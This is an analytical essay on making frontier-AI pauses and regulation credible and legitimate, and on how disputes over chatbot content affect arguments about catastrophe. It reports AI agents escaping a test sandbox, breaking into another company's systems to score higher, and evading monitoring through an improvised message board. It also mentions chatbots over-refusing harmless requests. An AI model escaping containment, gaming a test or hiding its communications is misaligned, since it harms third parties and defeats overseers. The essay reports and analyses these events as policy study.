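# How a pause or regulation of frontier AI can be made politically credible and legitimate

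## What is being proposed, and what credibility and legitimacy require

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time and the work of building the next ones. A few companies do most of that work, including the US companies OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. Researchers and campaigners have argued for limits on frontier AI since 2023. Legislators later joined them, and the heads of the companies did so in 2026. The main reason these groups give is catastrophic risk, meaning the risk that AI causes mass death or a lasting loss of human control, either through human misuse or through its own actions.

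The proposals vary in strength. Some would only require companies to publish more about their safety work. Others would impose a pause, which would halt the training or use of AI above a stated level for a set time or until some condition is met. Pacing is a middle option that deliberately limits how fast frontier AI advances without stopping it. Any of these proposals can fail for reasons unrelated to the size of the danger. People may suspect the backers' motives or expect nobody to comply, and those who stand to lose may deny that anyone had the right to impose the rule.

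### From the 2023 letter to the bills of 2026

*Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) was the first of these proposals to reach a wide public. It was an open letter from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, and more than 30,000 people signed it within a year. The signatories asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. OpenAI had released GPT-4 about a week before the letter. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all the key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories could not arrange a pause quickly. During the pause, laboratories and outside experts would write shared safety protocols for independent experts to audit.

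The leading companies did not pause. A year later, Aguirre (2024) wrote on the institute's behalf in *The Pause Letter* that they had, if anything, sped up, with vast new investments. Governments meanwhile chose milder measures. President Biden ordered developers to share safety test results with the US government, 28 countries signed a declaration on AI safety at a summit in Britain, and the European Parliament passed the EU's AI Act. Aguirre lists these among the events of the year after the letter, but they are weak evidence of its influence, since the European Commission had proposed the AI Act nearly two years before the letter.

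In 2025 the institute organized an appeal that went further than the 2023 letter. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reports that on 22 October a group including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and the right-wing broadcaster Steve Bannon called for a ban on superintelligence, AI that outperforms all humans at most cognitive tasks.

In the summer of 2026, a security failure at OpenAI gave the argument a concrete case. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own, inside a locked environment. The agents escaped to the open internet and broke into other companies' systems to score higher on the test, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring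 tool had flagged suspicious activity earlier, on 27 June. Staff traced it to agents using an improvised message board to move through the network, and the staff on call decided the test could continue.

In mid-July Hugging Face, a company that hosts public AI models and datasets, caught an intruder in its production systems. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), dated 16 July, attributes the whole attack to an autonomous AI agent system. The damage was small. The intruder reached a limited set of internal datasets and several credentials, and the company found no sign of tampering with its public models. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police without knowing who was responsible. Five days after the disclosure, OpenAI said its models were behind the breach, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging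 Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) stresses that models are most capable of such attacks when developers remove the safeguards against them. The case is therefore better evidence about what happens inside AI laboratories than about the products they sell.

The main events of 2026 in order:

- 7 April: Anthropic disclosed that Claude Mythos, an unreleased model, had found and exploited software flaws that had escaped notice for nearly two decades.
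- 4 June: Anthropic became the first leading laboratory to call explicitly for a globally coordinated way to pause.
- 16 and 21 July: Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, and OpenAI acknowledged its part.
- 23 July: Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and cited the intrusion. Their draft predates Hugging Face's disclosure by three days, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*.
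- 28 July: More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the means of slowing AI down, as Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, reported.
- 12 September: Within nine hours Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Elon Musk of SpaceX, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed slower development, by the count of Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.
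- 15 September: The Senate had three AI bills in view and no timetable for a vote on any, Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found.
- 23 September: Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled a bill to ban superintelligence.
- Late September: President Trump and six companies signed a voluntary safety accord.
- 3 November: Democrats won back Congress in the midterm elections and take control in January.
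- Early December: Members of Congress published two more frontier AI bills, which Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, rank with a revised third as the most serious so far.

### The range of restrictions

Disclosure is the weakest restriction. It requires a developer to tell the government or the public how it manages risk, but doesn't by itself stop the developer from doing anything. California's 2025 Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, for example, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents. Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argues that how California carries out the law will affect AI governance well beyond the state. Stronger rules also depend on disclosure, because regulators need to know what developers are doing before they can limit it.

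Under mandatory testing, someone other than the developer examines the model. IAPP's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* describes a second California law, passed in 2026, that requires a state agency to designate independent organizations to assess the risks of new frontier models. The September accord between Trump and the six companies looks similar because it covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, but it is voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The companies have agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, the accord's first deadline, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

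A test matters more when a bad result can keep a model off the market. In 2025, according to PYMNTS, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal proposed barring companies from deploying advanced systems until they met federal criteria. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act of December 2026 would require a license for each release, which Hashim and colleagues say would in effect write into law what the Trump administration already does informally. The AI Kill Switch Act would apply the same kind of power after release by requiring large developers to be able to throttle or shut down their most powerful models when the Secretary of Homeland Security orders it.

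Pacing applies earlier, during development. The SAFE AI Act, a House draft with two Democratic sponsors and one Republican, would let a federal agency limit how fast capabilities grow, or limit the inputs used to build frontier models. The agency could also require meaningful human oversight of AI research. That power is aimed at recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems. The Hugging Face intrusion shows why some people want rules that cover development. OpenAI's agents did their damage during an internal test, so a power that applies only when a company releases a product would not have covered them.

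A conditional pause stops work when a specified event occurs and lets it restart when a specified condition is met. In *Coordinated Pausing*, a proposal from the Centre for the Governance of AI, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops the relevant work and notified developers stop theirs. They resume after they have studied the danger and met agreed safety thresholds. In a survey of 51 experts that the proposal cites, 93% agreed that laboratories should pause if they find sufficiently dangerous capabilities. The survey was small, and "sufficiently" leaves open how dangerous a capability must be. The pause in the Sanders–Casar bill would instead last until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence exists and has issued safety rules.

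The last proposal is a ban on superintelligence. The 2025 statement calls for a prohibition until there is both broad scientific consensus that developers can proceed safely and controllably and strong public support. Its signatories disagree about how strong a demand this is. One of them, writing in Asia Times, called it an unequivocal call for a global ban. Another, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense", only a demand for adequate safety measures (quoted in Hardin (2026), *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*). Both readings fit the text, because the prohibition would be short if scientists quickly agreed and the public followed, but permanent if either condition could not be met.

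This order ranks the options by what they would ultimately prohibit. Ranking them by immediate disruption would give a different order, because a narrow ban on superintelligence would leave existing products alone, while a pause at the level of the newest model would stop every leading company's next project at once. The Sanders–Casar ban is broader than a narrow superintelligence ban. According to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026), it also covers "precursor" traits such as the capacity to deceive humans, and how much present-day AI it would cover depends on how regulators interpret those traits.

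### The camps

Sanders and Casar argue for a full halt to the most advanced AI work. Sanders argues that if the industry's leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them build something more advanced.

The laboratory heads who spoke up on 12 September want a controlled pace. So do the lead authors of three state AI safety laws, who wrote in a letter on the New York State Assembly's site (2026) that coordinated pacing is probably the only thing that can prevent a catastrophe. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, made the case on the grounds that no laboratory has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at top speed for much longer, as Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported. Alignment is the technical problem of building AI systems that try to do what their designers want.

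A third camp wants regulation without a pause. Representative Ro Khanna's plan, which Semafor outlined, would certify new models, make companies liable for harm and create a federal agency. People who support strict rules don't always support a ban. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, for example, praised Sanders and Casar for taking superintelligence seriously but asked for a more measured approach.

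Opponents of any new restriction argue mainly from the race with China. Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that whoever wins superintelligence wins, and Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) linked the lack of consensus in Congress to the president's opposition to regulation. But "no new restriction" describes Trump's position on legislation better than it describes what the White House has done. The administration signed the accord, and in October its new task force, the Super Intelligence Force, told laboratories to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

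### Credibility

A proposed restriction is credible to the degree that others have reason to believe that its proposers are sincere and that it will be kept. Critics usually attack sincerity first. On 12 September David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government, and wrote that if they did not, everyone would know they were after regulatory capture. A refusal would not prove this, because a company that wants everyone to slow down may still decline to do so alone, since its rivals would take the lead and the danger would remain. Axios compared the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each party does best by carrying on, whatever the others do, although all would be better off if all stopped. Sincere and insincere companies would both turn down the dare, so an observer needs other evidence to tell them apart.

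Sincerity would matter less if outsiders could check compliance. The 2023 signatories asked for a verifiable pause, but they named no inspector and didn't say how to measure "more powerful than GPT-4". The events at OpenAI show the problem with leaving a company to check itself. Its own tool raised the alarm on 27 June, but the public learned of the intrusion because a victim noticed it. *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) sets out three steps, the first of which is Amodei's proposal for embedded evaluators, outside inspectors with continuing, employee-like access to a company.

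Credibility also depends on whether a restriction will survive a change in circumstances. A company may mean its promise today and drop it when a competitor pulls ahead. Amodei acknowledges one such limit, which is that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China allows. Admitting this may make the proposal seem more honest, but it also lets everyone predict when the slowdown will end. Laws have a similar weakness. Most of the SAFE AI Act would take effect only after 18 months, which gives companies a long time to lobby against it.

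### Legitimacy

Legitimacy is the acceptance of a rule as rightfully made, including by people who lose from it. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf, writing about the European Union, distinguished input legitimacy, which depends on who had a say, from output legitimacy, which depends on whether the rule solves the problem. Vivien Schmidt later added throughput legitimacy, which depends on whether officials turn demands into rules openly and competently, answer for what they do, and give the affected parties a hearing. On Schmidt's account, input and output can partly make up for each other. People may tolerate a remote central bank, for instance, as long as prices stay stable. Good procedure cannot make a rule legitimate if nobody wanted it or it does not work, but secretive or biased procedure can discredit a rule that is both popular and effective.

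Advocates of restriction often cite polls as evidence on the input side. The poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its 2025 statement found 73% of Americans in favor of robust regulation and 64% against developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable. Only 5% supported the status quo of unregulated development. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, concluded from the last figure that 95% of Americans do not want a race to superintelligence. That does not follow, because people who dislike the status quo may want many different things in its place, and some respondents will have no opinion. A later Quinnipiac poll, cited in Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026), found 91% in favor of safety guardrails. Nearly every option from disclosure to a ban could count as a guardrail, so the result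 is evidence of support for doing something but gives little indication of which restriction the public would accept.

A rule can be credible without being legitimate, and vice versa. Suppose a president uses an emergency order to impose an overnight six-month pause on training any model above a fixed amount of computing power, puts inspectors in every large data center and cuts the power to any company that disobeys. Everyone will expect companies to obey, but many of those who lose by the pause will think it an abuse. Now suppose Congress adopts the same pause by a large majority after months of open hearings, but provides for no inspections or penalties. Hardly anyone could complain about how that pause was adopted, but no company would have reason to think its rivals were observing it. Once the public found out that companies had kept training in secret, the pause would probably lose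 output legitimacy too, because it would have failed to stop the training.

Regulatory capture is regulation that comes to serve the regulated firms at the public's expense. An accusation of capture damages the credibility of a proposal for restraint by implying that its proposers are lying about their motives, and its legitimacy by implying that the firms have bent the procedure in their own favor. The public is inclined to believe this accusation when companies ask for limits on AI, since 74% of Americans in the Quinnipiac poll said they do not trust the leaders of AI companies.

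## How quarrels over offensive AI output affect the case about catastrophe

Many people first encountered "AI safety" when a chatbot refused to tell a joke or added a lecture to its answer. Companies train chatbots this way to prevent offensive output, meaning text or images that a large part of the public finds insulting, biased, indecent or politically slanted. They call this work "safety" and use the same word for work to prevent catastrophe. A voter who resents the refusals may also discount warnings about catastrophe, and may reject a proposal to limit frontier AI before anyone has explained it.

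### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano, who had earlier led alignment research at OpenAI, described this danger in December 2022, two weeks after the company released ChatGPT. He began with the point that alignment is about whether AI systems try to do what their designers want, not about what the designers should want. A developer who has solved alignment can build a system that either writes erotica or refuses to, and that either comments on elections or stays silent.

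Existing systems often do things their designers did not intend, which lets researchers try out alignment methods before the stakes are high. In one common method, raters compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model toward the ones the raters prefer. The same procedure reduces false answers or crude jokes, depending on which the raters mark down. Christiano was most interested in using such methods to train honesty, which should become harder and more important once AI systems make claims that people cannot check.

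But companies also use these methods to make their products extremely cautious, and they may present those products as alignment's main successes. Christiano expected people annoyed by the products to conclude that alignment means making AI inoffensive, and to turn against all of it, including the work meant to keep future systems under human control. He put the total risk of an irreversible catastrophe, such as human extinction, at 10 to 20%, so a dispute about inoffensiveness isn't worth losing support for that work. To keep the two questions separate, he took no side as an alignment researcher on what chatbots may say, and asked only that developers not build and deploy systems with a significant risk of killing everyone.

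Christiano offered no data for this forecast, which was about alignment research, and its implications for a pause are less clear. Somebody who is angry that a company decides what a chatbot may say could reject everything called safety, but could just as well want the government to rein in the company. Christiano's own advice suits campaigners for a pause, since he told people who feared that AI would empower their political opponents to resist AI development itself rather than hope that nobody learns to control AI.

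### Objections and replies

One commenter on Christiano's post thought that a choice of models would prevent the backlash. Customers who can find an AI system that suits them have little reason to resent the others, so a backlash would come only if economies of scale left a few large companies that were all too prim for many users. Christiano doubted that choice would be enough. Someone who finds most interiors ugly may, with effort, find a house they like, but they still have to visit other people's. He added that people also get angry about things that don't affect them, but conceded that a backlash would be larger if every system behaved the same way than if only some did.

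Something like this test has since happened in the market. Elon Musk's company xAI released Grok, a chatbot that began as an "anti-woke" novelty, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act*. People who disliked cautious assistants then had an alternative, yet complaints about "woke AI" still reached the White House in 2025. That fits Christiano's reply, although nobody can know how strong the complaints would have been without Grok.

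Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI risk, raised a harder objection. Training the largest models costs so much that few companies can do it. Even if price competition kept their profits modest, those companies could give their systems the same ideology, either by agreement or by copying one another, and governments might encourage them. They would then hold the kind of cultural power that universities, newspapers and social media companies have today, but far more concentrated. Dai contrasted this with a world in which thousands of developers tinker with hand-written programs of similar ability, and almost anyone could find one that supported their outlook.

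If Dai is right, people who blame alignment are not just confused about the word. Better alignment makes a model follow its developer more closely, which gives anyone who distrusts the developer a reason to worry. Another commenter, who does not share AI developers' values, argued that an AI aligned to them certainly won't do what the commenter wants, while an unaligned one might. Christiano replied that people routinely make products we like even though their values differ from ours.

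He replied to Dai that companies that imposed their own ideology against their customers' wishes would probably break the law, and would at least become an obvious political target. He thought a shared ideology would most likely come from whichever faction was winning a wider political conflict. The legal claim is doubtful, since American companies are generally free to give their products an editorial slant. The political predictions have proved more accurate, as the order against "woke AI" shows.

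A different commenter thought the backlash had already begun. Stability AI had delayed its image generator Stable Diffusion 2.0 to retrain it on data without sexual images. The new version seemed worse at drawing people, and some users decided to train their own models. The commenter knew of one expensive machine bought for this purpose and had heard rumors of a second, which is thin evidence. But Stable Diffusion is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download and run its trained parameters, so its users could act on their annoyance. If many did, computing power and training skills would spread, making limits on frontier AI harder to enforce even if public opinion didn't change.

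### Three possible effects

Christiano's forecast describes one effect, association, in which people come to equate "safety" with censorship and discount warnings about catastrophe. Mobilization would have the opposite effect, because a scandal would persuade people that companies cannot handle AI responsibly and lead them to support regulation of any kind, including limits on frontier AI. In a third effect, diversion, lawmakers respond to a scandal with laws about content, which use up the time and goodwill that a frontier AI law would have needed.

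These effects can occur together, and in different people. Measuring them would require asking the same questions about catastrophic risk before and after a scandal, preferably with a comparison group that had not heard of it. Nobody appears to have done this for any of the cases below. The closest evidence comes from survey experiments on whether talk of present harms reduces worry about catastrophe, but they test arguments, not scandals. The cases do provide a good record of what companies, regulators and officials wrote and did.

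### Gemini's images and the order against "woke AI"

Google's Gemini chatbot began generating images of people in early February 2024. Users found that it changed the race or sex of historical figures, and conservatives in particular took the pictures as proof of a political agenda. Google had switched the feature off by 23 February. Raghavan (2024), writing for Google in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, explained that the company had tuned the feature to show a range of people because its users live all over the world, but had not allowed for requests where a range was plainly wrong. Raghavan added that the model had become far more cautious than Google intended and refused harmless requests.

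This account supports Christiano's point about technique, since Google tuned the same feature to avoid violent images, sexual images and depictions of real people. It does not support his point about presentation, because Raghavan apologized for the feature and did not mention alignment or present the feature as a success. People who mocked the images could conclude that Google was biased without forming any view on whether AI might escape human control. No poll showed that the episode changed opinions about catastrophic risk.

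The images did survive as a political example. On 23 July 2025 President Trump signed an order restricting which AI models federal agencies may buy. *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025) begins with three complaints. One model had changed the race or sex of the Pope, the Founding Fathers and Vikings, a description that fits Gemini, although the order does not name it. Another had refused to make images celebrating the achievements of white people but had made them for other groups. A third had generated a statement that a user should not misgender someone even to stop a nuclear apocalypse. Trump also called diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) "an existential threat to reliable AI". Both references to catastrophe in the order are therefore part of complaints about bias.

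The order's requirements are milder than its preamble. Agencies may buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers must not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's output, unless the user asks for them or can readily find out about them. A company can meet the neutrality requirement by disclosing its system prompt (the standing instructions it gives the model), its specifications or its test results. The order covers only federal purchases, and Trump wrote that the government should be hesitant to regulate how models work in the private market.

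Supporters of Trump's order against "woke" AI in government still had the pictures in mind. The activist Christopher Rufo, quoted in Legal Insurrection's *New Trump EO Bans Govt Purchases of AI Systems That Promote DEI*, celebrated the end of federal spending on AI that defaults to "black George Washington". Critics thought the order would produce what it condemned, AI output shaped by politics. AP News' *Trump's order to block 'woke' AI in government* (2025) said it encouraged companies to censor their chatbots and compared it to China's state-driven approach. Allyn (2025) quoted a technologist who asked whether a statement about the importance of measles vaccination would now count as politically charged. Ryan Hauser of the free-market Mercatus Center, quoted in The American Bazaar, called neutrality unworkable and expected laboratories to change their models' output to suit "the political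 requirements of the moment".

Hauser's complaint is close to what Christiano had told Dai, that pressure for a common ideology would come from the faction in power. The order is weak evidence of association, though, since it does not contain the words "alignment" or "safety". Trump objected to one way of steering models and demanded another, and an agency that insists on a truthful, neutral model is in effect asking the developer for better alignment. The order's more lasting effect was to make "woke" an official reason for refusing to do business with an AI company.

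### Grok's posts and images

Grok failed in the opposite direction in early July 2025, two weeks before Trump signed the order, when it posted antisemitic remarks and praise of Hitler on X, Musk's social network. xAI had recently instructed it not to shy away from politically incorrect claims. The Anti-Defamation League condemned the posts, and Poland's government said it would complain to the European Commission. xAI deleted the posts, dropped the instruction and apologized, blaming a code change for making Grok echo users' extremist posts.

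Grok's developer loosened its control over the chatbot's tone and got results it did not want, which is a small case of misalignment. Advocates of restriction could cite it as evidence that developers cannot predict how their own systems will behave. It seems to have counted for little in Washington. All the examples in Trump's order concern models that were too progressive, and none concerns Grok. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that Grok would join the military's AI platform (Lopez, *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*). Officials who treated left-leaning bias as a danger did not treat Grok's output as a reason to avoid its developer. The wider public may have reacted differently.

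The second Grok scandal did far more harm. In late 2025 and early 2026, users of X could ask Grok to undress real people in photographs. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images Grok generated at 23,000 or more. According to Computer Weekly's summary, the research group AI Forensics studied 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the last week of December. It found that 53% of the images showed people in "minimal attire", and 81% of those people appeared to be women.

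Regulators moved quickly. On 12 January, Britain's Ofcom (2026) opened a formal investigation into X under the Online Safety Act, which allows fines of up to 10% of a company's global revenue. Malaysia restricted Grok nationwide the same day, according to Daily Sabah's *UK's Ofcom probes X over Grok's sexualized AI images* (2026). Musk complained that critics wanted an "excuse for censorship", according to Ars Technica's *UK probes X over Grok CSAM scandal; Elon Musk cries censorship*, which cites the BBC. By 15 January X had told Ofcom that it had measures to stop the Grok account from making intimate images of people. It also announced blocks in countries where such images are illegal and limited image tools to paying subscribers, according to RPC's *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images*. In June, however, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes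 of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* (2026) reported that explicit images were still on the service.

The laws and rules that followed were about content. In September Ofcom (2026) warned companies that they had only weeks left to put in place measures against intimate images and deepfakes. An EU ban on "nudification" tools, which make nude images of real people, took effect in the first week of December, while the European Commission's investigation of X was still open. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed the new ban or just needed to enforce the rules it had. Those rules required X to assess the risks of its service every year. In three annual reports X never mentioned Grok as a risk, and rated the spread of child abuse images a "low risk item". Internal documents suggest that for most of 2025 Grok's safety team had two or three people.

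This looks like diversion, but the evidence is incomplete. Ofcom polices online content and has no power over how companies train frontier models, so its work on Grok took nothing away from work on catastrophe. Vergnolle complains that one content rule displaced enforcement of another. In the US Congress, the 2026 bills on frontier AI came after the Grok scandal, and the AI Kill Switch Act cited the Hugging Face intrusion, not Grok. Demonstrating diversion would require a frontier bill that stalled because legislators were busy with images, and none of these records contains one.

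The evidence of mobilization is better, though limited. Governments with very different politics acted against the same company within weeks, despite its owner's accusation of censorship. But they used powers they already had, against material that almost everyone accepts is illegal. The claim that parents horrified by the images became more willing to support a pause on training larger models so far rests only on anecdotes.

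### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon was not about offensive output, so it can help show whether the quarrel over such output had spread. On 9 January, Hegseth issued a strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Defense Department. In one paragraph, he wrote that DEI and social ideology had no place in the department, so it must not use models with ideological "tuning". In the next sentence, he wrote that the department must also use models free of company policies that limit lawful military applications. The heading over both was a promise to replace "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism" in the meaning of responsible AI. In a speech that month, he redefined responsible AI as truthful, secure and lawful AI without "equitable AI", and added that the department would not use models that "won't allow you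 to fight wars".

Defense One (2026) reported that the strategy treats responsible AI as one of the "blockers" to remove, but the memorandum uses that word for other things, including rules on data sharing and on testing and certification. In a separate passage about speed, Hegseth wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". The document that comes nearest to dismissing alignment therefore does so because of a military race, not because anyone confused alignment with political correctness.

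Anthropic had supplied its Claude models to defense agencies since 2024 under terms that prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The Pentagon now wanted a contract allowing all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* says that current models are too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons and that mass domestic surveillance violates fundamental rights. Hegseth called the company's concerns "understandable" at a meeting on 24 February but set a deadline for it to give way, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). He threatened either to designate Anthropic a security risk or to use emergency powers to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions.

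Anthropic refused, and on 27 February the administration began criticizing it in ideological terms. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and told every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth accused it of "corporate virtue-signaling" and of hiding behind the "sanctimonious rhetoric" of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which concern about catastrophic risk from AI is common. He said he would designate the company a supply chain risk. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026) notes that the government had never before applied that label to a domestic company.

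The department gave a different legal justification. In a four-page memorandum, Under Secretary Emil Michael warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during military operations, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also cited the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Government lawyers later added an ordinary complaint about an overcautious chatbot to the case that Anthropic was a threat to national security. In 2025, the commercial version of Claude had refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. Judge Rita Lin found no sign that anyone at the agency thought Anthropic had caused the refusals maliciously or even negligently.

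The courts have not settled who was right. Lin ruled in August that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism, and noted that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than other AI models. On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case under a different statute (Defense News, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026). The majority held that the Pentagon had "ample support" for finding that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). Anthropic has asked the full court to rehear the case, and Morse expects it to agree (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

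The Pentagon had a serious argument that was unrelated to "wokeness". An elected government has good reason to resist a private supplier that claims a say in how it fights, and Anthropic never disputed the department's right to find another vendor. Yet Trump and Hegseth publicly presented the dispute as one about left-wing ideology. They used "woke", a term familiar from complaints about image generators, against a limit on autonomous weapons, which is the clearest evidence of association in any of these cases. But it is evidence only about two officials who had their own reasons to discredit a critic. It is not known whether their audience came to think less of warnings about catastrophe.

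Officials called Anthropic's restrictions woke in February, but the government's later conduct suggests that they did not hold this view strongly. In April, six weeks after Trump's post, Anthropic announced Mythos, its model with unusual hacking ability, and senior officials took briefings and advice from the company about dangerous capabilities. White House officials met Amodei on 17 April to discuss working together, and the National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using the model. The September safety accord followed.

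People with warnings to give may also keep quiet, a kind of damage that Christiano's argument leaves out. Outside groups told Lin's court in March that the government's actions were chilling open discussion of AI safety. A company that watched Anthropic lose federal business could reasonably decide to say less about what its models might do, and a legislature that depends on companies for information about frontier AI would then learn less.

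### Keeping the two subjects apart

Someone designing a restriction can call rules about offensive output "content policy" and keep another term for catastrophic risk. Britain did something like this in February 2025, when the government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and announced that it would not work on bias or freedom of speech. But narrow wording can sound indifferent to people whom AI has already hurt. A campaigner who insisted after the Grok images that undressed children were "not a safety issue" would deserve to be criticized for indifference. Campaigners also can't control how opponents use words, as Hegseth's paragraph on responsible AI shows. A commenter on Christiano's post suggested a more modest measure, which was for OpenAI to state prominently that it had aligned ChatGPT to raters of its own choosing. Users could then direct their anger at the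 company instead of at the idea of steering a model. This would take little effort, but a company that publishes its choices gives critics exact words to attack.

Companies can also assign offensive output and catastrophic risk to separate staff. If one group decides whether a model may discuss abortion and another tests whether it can help build a weapon, the second group can testify about danger without having to defend the first group's decisions. Grok's reported team of two or three was too small to split usefully. Both groups also shape the same model, so they would have to negotiate over its training, and each could undo some of the other's work. Full separation would also keep useful information from the group responsible for catastrophic risk. When a chatbot praises Hitler after a change to its code, that group should want to know how the change got through.

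The case for separate laws on AI content and frontier AI is strongest in the United States, where a rule about what a model may say is likely to face a First Amendment challenge. A bill that combined such rules with limits on training would let opponents attack all of it as censorship. The EU instead put its nudification ban into the AI Act, which also covers the most capable general-purpose models. Separating them loses votes, however, because a bill confined to frontier AI gives child-safety groups little reason to fight for it. Such a bill must also compete with content bills for scarce time in the Senate.

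Letting adults choose a model's tone, how willing it is to swear or argue a political case, and how many warnings it adds would remove some of the irritation. Even Trump's order permits partisan output that a user asks for. Christiano's remark about ugly houses suggests that some backlash would remain, because people would still object to what other people's chatbots say. A more serious problem is that users can choose output that harms somebody else. Users also chose the Grok images, which harmed the people in the photographs, so user control has to stop short of such harm.

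Models also have to withhold dangerous knowledge, and here content policy is hardest to separate from catastrophic risk. Refusing to explain how to make a pathogen more contagious protects against catastrophe, but the refusal looks much like prudishness to a microbiologist with a legitimate question. Claude refused some requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention. The court record doesn't describe them, though an agency that studies infectious disease is bound to ask about pathogens. Anthropic fixed that problem by working with the agency to give it suitable access. Doing the same for every qualified user would mean checking who they are, which would cost money and reduce privacy, and those who fail the check will still think the model is censoring them.

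## Choosing whether to argue from present harms, catastrophe or both

Campaigners who keep catastrophic risk separate from disputes over offensive output still have to decide whether to argue from AI's other harms, such as lost jobs, biased decisions, fraud and deepfakes. They can argue from catastrophe alone, argue only from harms that people can already see, or combine the two by arguing that unaccountable companies are deploying systems they cannot control.

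The risk of catastrophe is the best argument for a pause, because only a danger that grows as systems become more powerful is a reason to stop building them. But voters would have to act on something that has not happened. Present harms have victims who can testify, but the remedies rarely affect frontier AI. A law against biased hiring software would not stop the next large training run, and a town that blocks a data center over electricity prices may approve it once the developer offers to pay for the power.

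Some politicians already argue from both present harms and catastrophe. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, presents the bill as a way to stop "AI oligarchs from building machines humans cannot control". William Lawrence, a Democratic House candidate in Michigan, drew on local fears about data centers, according to Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026). In September he cited researchers' warnings as evidence that AI companies were "gambling with our lives" and called for a pause on both new models and data centers.

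The word "cannot" weakens the combined argument because it describes the Hugging Face intrusion well, where OpenAI's agents broke out of a test, but describes Grok's undressing images poorly, since xAI could have restricted the feature from the start. The combined argument also leads most directly to accountability measures, such as audits and liability. To justify a pause, a campaigner has to add that nobody yet knows how to control the next systems, which is the catastrophe argument.

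### Joining the two causes or keeping them apart

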